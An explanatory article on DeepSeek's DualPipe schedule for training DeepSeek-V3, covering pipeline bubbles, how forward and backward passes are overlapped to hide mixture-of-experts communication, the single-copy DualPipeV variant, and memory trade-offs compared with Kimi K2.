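# DualPipe: DeepSeek-V3's bidirectional pipeline-parallel schedule

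## Why GPUs sit idle when a large mixture-of-experts model is trained

DualPipe is a schedule that determines which GPU works on which part of a large neural network during training, and in what order. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed it for DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on 2,048 GPUs, and first described it in V3's technical report of December 2024. DeepSeek's *DualPipe* page on GitHub credits the work to Jiashi Li, Chengqi Deng and the company's founder, Wenfeng Liang, and describes the schedule as designed for training V3 and R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

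DeepSeek published the DualPipe code on 27 February 2025, the fourth day of its "Open Source Week". The company released five code repositories over the five days, according to Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025). On the same day as the DualPipe release, Qi, Wan and colleagues argued in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (2025) that the schedule did not need its bidirectional part. DeepSeek later added their variant to its code as DualPipeV.

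Schedules matter because GPUs in a large training run can spend much of their time waiting. They wait partly because of how engineers divide the model's layers among them, and partly because of the network traffic that a mixture-of-experts model generates inside those layers.

### Stages, micro-batches and bubbles

A language model is a stack of layers, each with numerical weights that training adjusts. In the forward pass, text enters the first layer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes numbers, called activations, that it passes to the next. The model then predicts the next token, and a loss function measures the error. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. The backward pass also needs the activations,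 so the GPU must keep them in memory until then.

Large models do not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory for training Meta's Llama-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 12,900 GB, counting weights, gradients, optimizer data and activations. The GPUs that DeepSeek used hold 80 GB each.

One way to spread the load is pipeline parallelism (PP), which cuts the stack of layers into consecutive stages and gives each stage to a different GPU. Each position in the pipeline is called a PP rank. With four stages, GPU 1 runs the first quarter of the layers and passes its activations to GPU 2, and so on to GPU 4. Gradients then travel back from GPU 4 to GPU 1. If the whole batch of training text moved through in one piece, only one GPU would work at any moment and each would idle three quarters of the time. Splitting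 the batch into micro-batches reduces this idling, because GPU 1 can start on the second micro-batch while GPU 2 handles the first.

This shrinks the idle time but does not remove it. Suppose that the batch has eight micro-batches and, as Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, assume in their diagrams, that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Let one stage need one unit of time for the forward pass of a micro-batch and two for the backward pass. If the GPUs run all the forward passes before any backward pass, as in an early schedule called GPipe, the timetable looks like this:

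| GPU | Forward passes | Backward passes | Working | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 17 to 33 | 24 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 15 to 31 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 to 10 | 13 to 29 | 24 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 to 11 | 11 to 27 | 24 | 9 |

GPU 4 is idle until time 3, when the first activations reach it. GPU 1 finishes its forward passes at time 8 and then waits until time 17 for the first gradient. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles. In this example, each GPU is idle for nine units of time for every 24 it spends working, a ratio of three eighths.

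The next batch cannot fill the gaps because it needs the updated weights, and the optimizer can update them only when the gradients of all eight micro-batches are in. Some schedules drop this requirement and let batches overlap, but they then compute with inconsistent versions of the weights. Using more micro-batches per batch also helps, since the bubble stays at nine units while the work grows. A longer pipeline has a larger bubble, so with sixteen stages it would take 40 micro-batches to bring the bubble back to three eighths of the work.

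GPipe has a further drawback, which is memory. GPU 1 must hold the activations of all eight micro-batches until the gradients return. The standard schedule today is 1F1B, short for "one forward, one backward", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes it as the choice of most production systems. It has three phases:

1. In the warm-up, each GPU runs a few forward passes to fill the pipeline, with one more at each stage than at the stage after it.
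2. In the steady state, each GPU alternates one forward and one backward pass.
3. In the cool-down, the GPUs run the backward passes that remain.

Because backward passes start early, GPU 1 never holds activations for more than four micro-batches, the number of stages. The bubble stays the same size, and the batch in the example still finishes at time 33. However, 1F1B leaves memory for more micro-batches, which indirectly reduces the share of time the GPUs sit idle.

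### Splitting the backward pass

A better schedule has to look inside the backward pass, which consists of two computations. Take a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *M* to get *z* = *Mx*. During the backward pass, the gradient of the loss with respect to *z* arrives from further up the model; call it *g*. *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on pipeline scheduling, sets out its two uses:

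- The input gradient, *M*ᵀ*g*, tells the layer below how its output affected the loss. The GPU with the previous stage is waiting for it.
- The weight gradient, *gx*ᵀ, tells the optimizer how to change *M*. No other stage needs it, and it can wait until the end of the batch.

Training software traditionally computes input gradients and weight gradients in a single operation. In a pipeline, GPU 3 therefore waits while GPU 4 computes weight gradients that GPU 3 doesn't need. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) separated the two computations in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*. Their schedules send input gradients back immediately and compute weight gradients when a GPU would otherwise be idle.

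If forward passes, input gradients and weight gradients each take one unit of time, a schedule that Qi and colleagues designed by hand cuts the bubble to a third of that in 1F1B without raising peak memory. In the four-stage example, each GPU would idle for three units instead of nine, and the batch would finish at time 27. Running times in real stages are less regular, so Qi and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for a schedule using measured running times and a memory limit. When the limit equals the peak memory of 1F1B, they call the resulting schedule ZB-1p. DeepSeek writes the name as ZB1P and uses the schedule as one of the two baselines for DualPipe.

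The measured gains are smaller than the idealized ones because the bubble is only part of the running time. On a 28-billion-parameter model spread over 32 GPUs, ZB-1p raised throughput over 1F1B by about 14% with 96 micro-batches and by 9% with 256, while memory rose from 43 to 44 GB. A version allowed twice as much memory for activations removed nearly all of the bubble and raised throughput over 1F1B by 30% with 96 micro-batches, but it needed 74 GB.

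A chunk is the forward or backward work that one stage does for one micro-batch. DeepSeek writes *F* for the time of a forward chunk, *B* for the time of a full backward chunk, and *W* for the part of *B* used to compute weight gradients, but Qi and colleagues use *B* for the input gradients alone.

### Sending tokens to their experts

Everything so far applies to any large model. V3 has an additional problem, which comes from its mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. In most of its layers, a large block of weights gives way to many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 256 such experts per MoE layer. Each token uses eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model therefore has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. (NVIDIA counts 685 billion, because it includes a 14-billion-parameter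 add-on that predicts further tokens ahead.)

The mixture-of-experts design saves a great deal of arithmetic. DeepSeek's own hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama-405B, which has fewer parameters in total. But all 671 billion of V3's parameters still have to be held in GPU memory. So V3 needs as many GPUs as a very large model but gives each of them relatively little to compute.

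The usual way to place the experts is expert parallelism (EP), in which each GPU holds a few experts from every MoE layer in its stage. The experts that a token needs are then mostly on other GPUs, and each MoE layer runs in four steps:

1. The router chooses the experts for each token.
2. In the dispatch step, every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts.
3. The experts process the tokens they have received.
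4. In the combine step, the results travel back to the GPUs that the tokens came from.

Dispatch and combine are both all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU in the group may send data to every other. V3 has 58 MoE layers, so a forward pass through the whole model involves 116 exchanges, and the backward pass adds another 116.

Pipeline parallelism puts less load on the network than expert parallelism, because each GPU sends activations to one neighbour, once per chunk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that a typical transfer is 128 MB and takes 2.6 milliseconds over a fast link between servers. An exchange among experts can take longer, and a forward chunk of V3 contains about eight such exchanges, since each stage has about four layers.

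An exchange takes much longer when it extends beyond one server, or node, which normally holds eight GPUs. NVIDIA's report gives timings for standard dispatch software on H100 GPUs, with 256 experts and data of the same width as V3's. A dispatch took 1.3 milliseconds among eight GPUs, 5.8 among 16, and 9.2 among 64. Most of the increase came between one node and two.

### V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with 16-way pipeline parallelism and 64-way expert parallelism. Each position in the pipeline had 128 GPUs, enough for two expert-parallel groups of 64, and each group spanned eight nodes. Each GPU held four of the 256 experts in every MoE layer assigned to it.

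DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism, a third common method, which splits a layer's individual weight matrices across GPUs. The GPUs must then add up their partial results several times per layer, so engineers normally use the method only over the fast links inside a node. Zhao and colleagues explain that on DeepSeek's hardware those links were too slow for tensor parallelism to be efficient in training.

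DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800 GPUs, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The H100's NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a node, runs at 900 GB/s. NVIDIA cut this to 400 GB/s on the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the limit, and that the bureau dropped the criterion a year later because such chips could still offer nearly comparable training capability.

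The H800 is also slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, but language models are trained at much lower precision, so its disadvantage for DeepSeek was almost entirely in communication. NVLink on the H800 offers 200 GB/s in each direction, of which Zhao and colleagues say about 160 is achievable. Data travels between nodes over InfiniBand, a network technology for large clusters. Each node had eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, and each card offered a nominal 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice.

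Data moved about four times as fast inside a node as between nodes, so DeepSeek limited the router to experts on at most four of the eight nodes for any token. A token sent to several experts on the same node crossed InfiniBand once, and NVLink then carried it to the GPUs holding those experts.

DeepSeek reported that expert parallelism across nodes required about as much communication time as computation time in V3. If no computation ran during the exchanges, the GPUs would spend about half their time on each chunk waiting for data. Engineers call this waiting exposed communication.

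The main cause of this ratio was probably the network between nodes, which the export rules had not slowed. In its report, NVIDIA estimates that unoptimized exchanges take 40 to 60% of training time when V3 runs with 64-way expert parallelism on H100s, which have full-speed NVLink. The figure is around 20% on a newer system that connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, so that the exchanges never use the slower network. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's communication software was not the standard kind.

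Neither 1F1B nor ZB1P deals with exposed communication, because both rearrange work to fill the gaps between chunks, while dispatch and combine happen inside the chunks. Within a single micro-batch, the GPU also has little else to do during these exchanges. The shared expert can run, but the other experts cannot start until their tokens arrive, and the next layer cannot start until the results are back.

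## Hiding communication by pairing a forward pass with a backward pass

DualPipe fills this waiting time with work from a second micro-batch. One micro-batch is on its forward pass and the other is on its backward pass. While the tokens of one travel to their experts or back, the GPU computes for the other.

### One overlapped pair, step by step

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek divides each chunk into four components:

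1. Attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it.
2. Dispatch.
3. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), which here means the computation inside the experts.
4. Combine.

A V3 chunk covers about four layers, so the sequence repeats about four times. A backward chunk runs the sequence in reverse. Combine sends gradients to the experts, the experts compute, and dispatch sends gradients back. In *DeepEP*, DeepSeek's communication library by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), the backward pass of a combine calls the dispatch function, and vice versa.

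DualPipe further splits the attention and MLP computations in a backward chunk into two parts, one for input gradients and one for weight gradients. Zero-bubble schedules use this split to fill gaps between chunks, but DualPipe also uses it within a chunk. The backward dispatch needs only the experts' input gradients, so the GPU computes those first, then computes the weight gradients while the input gradients are sent over the network.

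DeepSeek's ordering amounts to four steps per layer:

| Step | The GPU computes | The network carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backward: input gradients of the experts | Forward: tokens to their experts (dispatch) |
| 2 | Backward: weight gradients of the experts. Forward: the experts | Backward: gradients returning from the experts (dispatch) |
| 3 | Backward: input gradients of attention | Forward: results returning from the experts (combine) |
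| 4 | Backward: weight gradients of attention. Forward: attention in the next layer up | Backward: gradients to the experts of the next layer down (combine) |

Each exchange delivers data that the GPU needs in the next step. The tokens sent in step 1 reach their experts in time for the forward computation in step 2, and the gradients that return in step 2 are ready for attention in step 3. After step 4, the cycle starts again, with the forward micro-batch one layer higher and the backward micro-batch one layer lower. At the end of a chunk, the transfers to neighbouring pipeline stages also fit into step 4.

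The overlap only works if the forward and backward chunks come from different micro-batches, because a micro-batch's backward pass cannot start until its forward pass has ended. In ordinary 1F1B, the last GPU runs each micro-batch's backward pass immediately after its forward pass, so it cannot overlap the two. DualPipe avoids this problem by pairing micro-batches that entered the pipeline from opposite ends. NVIDIA's training software, Megatron-Core, uses a simpler solution in which each GPU runs one extra micro-batch at the end of the warm-up, so that neighbouring forward and backward passes always belong to different micro-batches.

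### Why the pair needs a backward pass

Two forward passes are also independent of each other, so engineers could overlap them in the same way. NVIDIA considered this option in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* and preferred the mixed pair. A forward pass involves as many exchanges as a backward pass but only about half the computation, so there is less work to hide the exchanges behind.

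A small calculation shows the difference. Let a forward chunk take one unit of computation and a backward chunk two. In V3, communication takes about as long as computation overall, which makes 1.5 units of communication for each chunk. If overlap were perfect, a pair would take as long as the larger of its two totals:

| Pair | Computation | Communication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forward chunks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
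| Two backward chunks | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| One forward, one backward | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two micro-batches would therefore take twelve units without overlap, seven if forward passes were paired with each other and backward passes with each other, and six if each forward pass were paired with a backward pass. According to NVIDIA, overlapping two forward passes also doubles the peak memory for activations, while overlapping a forward pass with a backward pass needs no extra memory.

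The first forward pass and the last backward pass have no pass to pair with, so their communication stays exposed. This matters less when a batch contains more micro-batches.

### Sharing the GPU between computing and sending

Sending data also takes work on the GPU, although the table above treats the GPU and the network as separate. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do its processing, to run dispatch and combine. Giving more SMs to communication can speed up the exchanges, but it slows down the computation meant to hide them. DeepSeek's engineers tuned this split by hand.

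The SMs are busy because tokens bound for another node travel over InfiniBand and then NVLink. A token first goes to the GPU that has the same position in that node as the sender has in its own. That GPU forwards it to the one with the right expert, without waiting for later tokens to arrive. DeepSeek organised the 20 SMs into ten channels, in which separate groups of threads handle three jobs:

- sending over InfiniBand;
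- forwarding from InfiniBand to NVLink;
- receiving over NVLink.

The software shifts threads between these jobs as the load changes. The combine step uses the same route in reverse and adds up results along the way, so the outputs of several experts on one node can cross InfiniBand as a single sum.

The router limits each token to four nodes. It rates every node by adding up the scores of the token's two best-matching experts there, keeps the four highest-rated nodes, and picks the token's eight experts from them. Eight experts chosen at random from all 256 would occupy 5.3 of the eight nodes on average, so the limit reduces traffic by roughly a quarter compared with random choice.

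DeepSeek calculated that NVLink still had spare capacity under this arrangement. With NVLink at 160 GB/s and InfiniBand at a nominal 50 GB/s, NVLink can deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to bring it to the node. V3 uses only two experts per node on average when a token goes to four nodes, so DeepSeek concluded that the model could use up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead. The routing limit is part of the model's design and restricts which experts a token can use, and the V3 report presents it as a condition for nearly complete overlap.

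The second version of *DeepEP* has since cut the number of SMs needed for training like V3's from 24 in the first version to between four and six, with equal or better performance. It also includes an experimental method for pipeline transfers that uses no SMs.

### The claim that DeepSeek bypassed CUDA

Communication can slow computation even on the SMs it does not occupy, because all SMs share the L2 cache. DeepSeek reduced this interference by automatically tuning the size of the blocks of data it sent and by using customised instructions in PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA GPUs.

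In January 2025, this detail led to a popular claim that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA for some functions*, citing an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities Korea, presented PTX as an alternative to CUDA and one source of DeepSeek's efficiency.

But PTX has been part of CUDA from the beginning, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*. The CUDA compiler translates a GPU program written in C++ first into PTX and then into code for a particular GPU. Developers can also write PTX by hand, and NVIDIA says some do so for short pieces of code that run billions of times, where small gains add up.

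DeepSeek was therefore working at a lower level of CUDA than most developers do. It still depended on NVIDIA, since CUDA compiles PTX for NVIDIA's GPUs. The overlap comes from the order of the work, so in principle it does not depend on PTX. The special instructions reduce the overlap's side effects, and *DeepEP* has a setting that turns off the more aggressive load and store instructions in its older code.

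### How much communication the overlap hides

DeepSeek's best-known description of the result is "near-zero all-to-all communication overhead". The phrase refers to larger models, which could still spread small experts across nodes with this little overhead as long as the ratio of computation to communication stayed constant. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that all communication can be hidden within a single pair of chunks, but that DualPipe hides most of it over training as a whole. The report does not compare training speed with and without the overlap.

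DeepSeek (2025) provided some direct evidence in February 2025 by publishing profiling traces, which record what a GPU does over time. The training trace shows one forward chunk overlapping with one backward chunk. Each chunk contains four MoE layers, and the setup uses the same 64-way expert parallelism as V3's training, with sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Anyone can open the file in a browser to see which computation runs during each exchange.

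DeepSeek omitted the transfers between pipeline stages for simplicity, so the trace does not show whether the overlap hides those as well. The trace also covers only one pair of passes, so it does not show the start or end of a batch, or any bubbles.

DeepSeek also simplified the setup by simulating perfectly balanced routing, in which every expert receives the same number of tokens. In real training, a GPU with popular experts has more tokens to receive and process, and the others may have to wait for it. After each step, V3's training made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen, which kept the load fairly even. But that adjustment relied on totals for the whole batch, so individual micro-batches could still be uneven. The trace is best read as showing what the overlap achieves under good conditions.

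NVIDIA has published more informative measurements. In March 2026, NVIDIA's Megatron-Core report described a version of the method that merges neighbouring forward and backward passes on top of ordinary 1F1B, without feeding the pipeline from both ends. NVIDIA tested it by training DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. With an efficient communication library but no overlap, exchanges among experts took 30 to 40% of the time for each training iteration. With overlap, their share fell below 5%, and 93% of the communication time was hidden. (A summary later in the report gives a looser figure of under 10%.)

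These results support the core of DeepSeek's claim, because the same kind of pairing hid nearly all of the expert communication in the same model, though on GPUs with faster NVLink.

Hidden communication still slows computation, however. Reserving 20 SMs per GPU for communication reduced the efficiency of matrix multiplication by about 20% in NVIDIA's benchmark. That is more than the 15% of SMs reserved, perhaps because computation and communication also compete for memory and cache.

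As a rough estimate, suppose an iteration takes 100 units of time without overlap, 35 of them for expert communication. Hiding 93% of the communication would cut the total to about 67. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication takes a little under half of V3's execution time. If it accounts for half of the 65 units of computation and runs at 80% of its former speed, it adds about eight units, for a total of about 76. On these assumptions, the iteration is still much faster, but reserving SMs cancels about a quarter of the saving. "Near-zero overhead" is therefore a fair description of the time spent waiting for communication, but it leaves out the slowdown in computation. With only four to six SMs reserved, that slowdown would probably be smaller.

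Overlap can also fail to speed up training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI. The team tried two overlap schemes and adopted neither, because running communication and computation together can slow both down by more time than the overlap saves. Their main method for exchanging tokens works inside a single node, where fast links keep the exchanges short, so they probably had less to gain from overlap than DeepSeek, whose exchanges spanned eight nodes.

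### Overlap within a layer in DeepSeek-V4

For its next major model, DeepSeek developed a way to overlap communication and computation inside a single MoE layer, without a second micro-batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes splitting the experts into small groups called waves. The experts in a wave start computing as soon as all their tokens have arrived. Meanwhile, the network brings in tokens for the next wave and sends out the results of the previous one. A single GPU program, which DeepSeek released as MegaMoE, handles both the communication and the computation.

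Dispatch and combine can hide behind the experts in this way only if the experts' computation takes at least as long. DeepSeek expresses the condition as

*C*/*B* ≤ *V*comp/*V*comm,

where *C* is the GPU's peak computing speed, *B* is the network bandwidth, and the right-hand side is the number of operations per byte sent. Take a token represented by *h* numbers and an expert with an inner width of *d*. The expert has three weight matrices of size *h* × *d* and performs two operations per weight, which makes 6*hd* operations. Dispatch sends one byte per number and combine sends two, or 3*h* bytes in all. The ratio is 2*d*, which comes to 6,144 operations per byte for the larger V4 model, V4-Pro. Each GB/s of bandwidth is then enough to hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Wider experts make the condition easier to meet, and smaller ones make it harder.

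DeepSeek found that communication took less time than computation within a V4 MoE layer. In V3's training, communication took about as long as attention and expert computation combined. Expert computation alone was too short to hide it, so the communication also had to overlap with other computation.

The wave method ran trained models 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that did not fuse the steps, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. These figures are for inference and do not measure training speed. Tao and colleagues tried a single large program for MoE layers in their training software but decided against it. DeepSeek notes that such a program puts a heavy load on the processor, memory and network at once, so the GPU's power limit can slow it down.

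*DeepSeek-V4* states that V4's training framework builds on V3's and that DeepSeek adjusted the "DualPipe 1F1B overlapping scheme" for a new kind of residual connection called mHC. A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. mHC widens this path into several parallel streams, so each pipeline stage has more data to pass to the next. DeepSeek changed the overlap to accommodate the extra traffic and to run some mHC operations alongside other work. With these and other optimisations, mHC added 6.7% to the time of an overlapped forward-backward stage.

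*mHC* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the design, explains the changes to the schedule in more detail. Some mHC operations must finish before communication can continue, so the GPU gives them priority over other computation. DeepSeek also avoided attention programs that occupy the SMs for long stretches, so that urgent work can interrupt attention. Each stage stores its first input, so it can recompute discarded activations during the backward pass without waiting for data from another stage.

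## Feeding the pipeline from both ends: idle time, memory and the single-copy version

DualPipe gets its forward-backward pairs by sending half of the micro-batches through the pipeline in the opposite direction.

### Eight GPUs and 20 micro-batches

DeepSeek illustrates DualPipe with eight PP ranks, treated here as eight GPUs, and 20 micro-batches. Ten enter at GPU 1 and travel to GPU 8, while the other ten go from GPU 8 to GPU 1.

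Every micro-batch passes through all eight stages of the model in order. GPU 1 therefore holds stage 1 for the micro-batches that start there and stage 8 for those that finish there. GPU 2 holds stages 2 and 7, GPU 3 holds stages 3 and 6, and so on up to GPU 8, which holds the same two stages as GPU 1. Each stage is on two GPUs, so the pipeline contains two complete copies of the model. Each copy processes half of the micro-batches, so the GPUs have to add the gradients from both copies before the optimizer updates the weights.

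The timetable is symmetrical. GPU 8 follows the same schedule as GPU 1, GPU 7 the same as GPU 2, and so on. In the published code, the number of passes in each phase depends on how far a GPU is from the end of the pipeline:

| GPUs | Warm-up: forward passes from the near end | Warm-up: forward passes from the far end | Main phase: forward-backward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
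| 2 and 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 and 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

During the warm-up, GPU 1 has time for exactly seven forward passes before the first micro-batch from GPU 8 reaches it. That micro-batch has only its last stage left, so GPU 1 runs that stage and can start the backward pass immediately. GPUs 4 and 5 wait longest for their first work, for the length of three forward passes, whereas in a one-way pipeline GPU 8 would wait for seven.

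In the main phase, each GPU alternates between running a forward pass for a micro-batch from the near end together with a backward pass for one from the far end, and running the same pair with the ends swapped. GPUs 4 and 5 run the two passes in their first pair one after the other, to shorten the bubble. The GPUs near the ends also run some single passes before the main phase and some more pairs after it.

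In the cool-down, only backward passes remain. The GPUs fill some of the gaps with postponed weight gradients, as in ZB1P.

Before DualPipe, *Chimera* (Li and Hoefler, 2021) ran two pipelines in opposite directions through the same GPUs, also with two copies of the weights. With *D* stages, its schedule has *D* − 2 idle slots, compared with 2(*D* − 1) for GPipe or 1F1B. For eight stages, that is 6 instead of 14. Li and Hoefler reported 1.16 to 2.34 times the throughput of earlier pipeline methods when training a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 2,048 nodes of the Piz Daint supercomputer.

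Chimera runs one chunk at a time on each GPU, whereas DualPipe runs a forward and a backward chunk together. According to the V3 report, Chimera also requires the number of micro-batches to be a multiple of the number of stages, while DualPipe only requires both numbers to be even. DeepSeek's example, with 20 micro-batches on eight ranks, would not meet Chimera's requirement.

### How much idle time remains

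DeepSeek gives each schedule's bubble formula and memory requirement. In the formulas, *F*, *B* and *W* are the forward, full backward and weight-gradient times, and *F&B* is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pair. The two columns of numbers show the formulas' results for eight ranks, using illustrative times rather than measured ones.

| Schedule | Bubble | Without communication | Communication equal to computation | Copies of the weights | Peak activations |
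|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 21 | 42 | 1 | PP |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 7 | 28 | 1 | PP |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(*F&B* + *B* − 3*W*) | 6 | 10.5 | 2 | PP + 1 |

In the first case, where *F* = 1, *B* = 2, *W* = 1 and *F&B* = 3, DualPipe barely improves on ZB1P. Feeding the pipeline from both ends cuts the multiplier from 7 to 3, but the second bracket doubles from 1 to 2, partly because tying a forward pass to a backward pass makes the schedule less flexible.

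The second case adds 1.5 units of communication to each chunk, as in the earlier comparison of pairs, so *F* = 2.5 and *B* = 3.5, while *F&B* stays at 3. DualPipe's bubble is now 10.5 units, compared with 28 for ZB1P.

Overlap accounts for 9 of the 17.5 units saved, and the two-way pipeline for the other 8.5. If the paired passes ran one after the other, *F&B* would be 6 and DualPipe's bubble would be 19.5 units.

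But the formulas measure only idle time between chunks. Overlap also shortens the main phase, because each pair takes three units instead of six. In DeepSeek's example, GPU 4 overlaps 11 pairs, saving another 33 units. Longer batches add more pairs without enlarging the bubble. On these assumptions, most of DualPipe's gain over ZB1P comes from overlap, and much less comes from the two-way pipeline.

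### DeepSeek's measurements on 2,048 GPUs

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues published a breakdown of a V3 training step, which is the processing of one full batch. The step took 19.93 seconds on 2,048 GPUs:

| Part of the step | Label in the original | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped forward and backward passes | 1F1B | 13.95 | 70% |
| Bubble | bubble | 2.06 | 10% |
| Separate input-gradient computation | 1B | 1.99 | 10% |
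| Separate forward passes | 1F | 1.13 | 6% |
| Separate weight-gradient computation | 1W | 0.48 | 2% |
| Optimizer | opt | 0.29 | 1% |

"1F1B" here appears to mean the phase in which forward and backward passes overlap, rather than the standard schedule of that name. Zhao and colleagues do not define the label, but the listed parts add up to almost the whole step, which supports this reading. Their "1B" covers only input gradients, whereas *B* in the bubble formulas also includes weight gradients.

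Passes outside the overlapped phase took about 18% of the step. Communication in those passes was probably not fully hidden by computation, so the bubble was not the only remaining source of idle time.

The table compares two network layouts, which performed almost identically. It includes no run with 1F1B or ZB1P, so it shows how much idle time remained under DualPipe but not how much DualPipe removed.

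Zhao and colleagues also report a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38.9%. MFU is the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation. They calculated this figure using only causal attention, in which each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. Counting the full attention matrix, as some other software does, gives 43.7%. Both percentages are relative to the GPU's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. V3's training did much of its work in a faster 8-bit format, and utilization would be lower if measured against the 8-bit peak.

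### Removing the second copy

Qi and colleagues at Sea AI Lab objected to the second copy because DualPipe is symmetric. The two GPUs in each mirrored pair, such as GPUs 1 and 8, hold the same stages and follow the same timetable, so the eight GPUs form two identical halves.

Suppose only GPUs 1 to 4 remain. A micro-batch enters at GPU 1 and passes through stages 1 to 4. In DualPipe it would next move to GPU 5 for stage 5, but GPU 4 also holds stage 5, so the micro-batch can stay there. It then travels back through GPUs 3, 2 and 1 for stages 6, 7 and 8, forming a V. When it turns around, it takes the place of a micro-batch that would have arrived from the other half of the pipeline, so each GPU can keep its schedule.

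Four GPUs now hold one copy of the model. This saves no memory per GPU, because each still holds two stages of the original size. To use all eight GPUs, engineers can divide the model into 16 smaller stages. GPU 1 then holds stages 1 and 16, GPU 2 holds stages 2 and 15, and so on. Each GPU stores half as many parameters as under DualPipe.

Qi and colleagues called this the cut-in-half schedule. With *d* GPUs in the pipeline, it compares with DualPipe as follows:

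| | DualPipe | Cut-in-half |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | (*d*/2 − 1)(*F&B* + *B* − 3*W*) | ((*d* − 1)/2)(*F&B* + *B* − 3*W*) |
| Copies of the weights | 2 | 1 |
| Peak activations | *d* + 1 | *d* + 1/2 |
| Traffic between stages | 1× | 2× |

Traffic doubles because each micro-batch crosses the pipeline and comes back. With eight GPUs, a forward pass takes 14 transfers instead of seven. Qi and colleagues considered this worthwhile because pipeline traffic is small compared with the exchanges among experts.

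The bubble grows only slightly. For V3's 16 ranks, its multiplier would rise from 7 to 7.5. If the measured 2.06-second bubble grew in proportion, it would gain about 0.15 seconds, or less than 1% of the step.

DeepSeek's adoption of the method, as DualPipeV, came too late for V3, which the company had already trained with two copies.

The forward-backward pairing also creates some idle time. Qi and colleagues showed that without expert parallelism, separating the paired passes and rearranging them can produce ZB-V, a schedule with no bubble. They described cut-in-half as a version of ZB-V specialised for expert parallelism.

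### When two copies are affordable

In the V3 report, DeepSeek acknowledged the second copy of the weights but argued that it did not increase memory use much, because V3 used a large expert-parallel group. *Memory*, a case study of V3's memory use, helps explain why. V3's expert weights outnumber the other weights in its layers by more than 40 to one, so 64-way expert parallelism spreads most of the second copy across 64 GPUs.

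The second copy, including gradients, would take roughly 10 GB of the H800's 80 GB, which is manageable but not negligible. About 655 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters belong to experts. Split across 16 pipeline stages and 64 expert-parallel GPUs, they come to about 0.64 billion per GPU. The remaining 16 billion are split only across the stages, which adds one billion per GPU. Each of these 1.64 billion parameters takes two bytes for the weight and four for its gradient, or about 10 GB in total.

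Moonshot AI rejected DualPipe for Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that it also trained on H800s. According to the *K2 Technical Report* (2025), DualPipe would have doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients, which would have required more parallelism. A longer pipeline would have created larger bubbles, and a larger expert-parallel group would have slowed the exchanges.

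K2 used 16-way pipeline parallelism and only 16-way expert parallelism. Its parameters and gradients took about 6 TB across 256 GPUs, or roughly 24 GB each. Optimizer states and other data brought the total to about 30 GB per GPU before activations. A second copy of the parameters and gradients would have raised this to about 54 GB. Memory was already so tight that Moonshot recomputed some activations and moved the rest to CPU memory.

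The size of the expert-parallel group explains most of the difference. With K2's 16-way expert parallelism, even V3's copy would have needed about 21 GB per GPU. Moonshot had reason to keep the group small, because K2 has 64 attention heads, half as many as V3, so its attention computation is shorter and leaves less time to hide communication. So DeepSeek and Moonshot could both be right about their own models.

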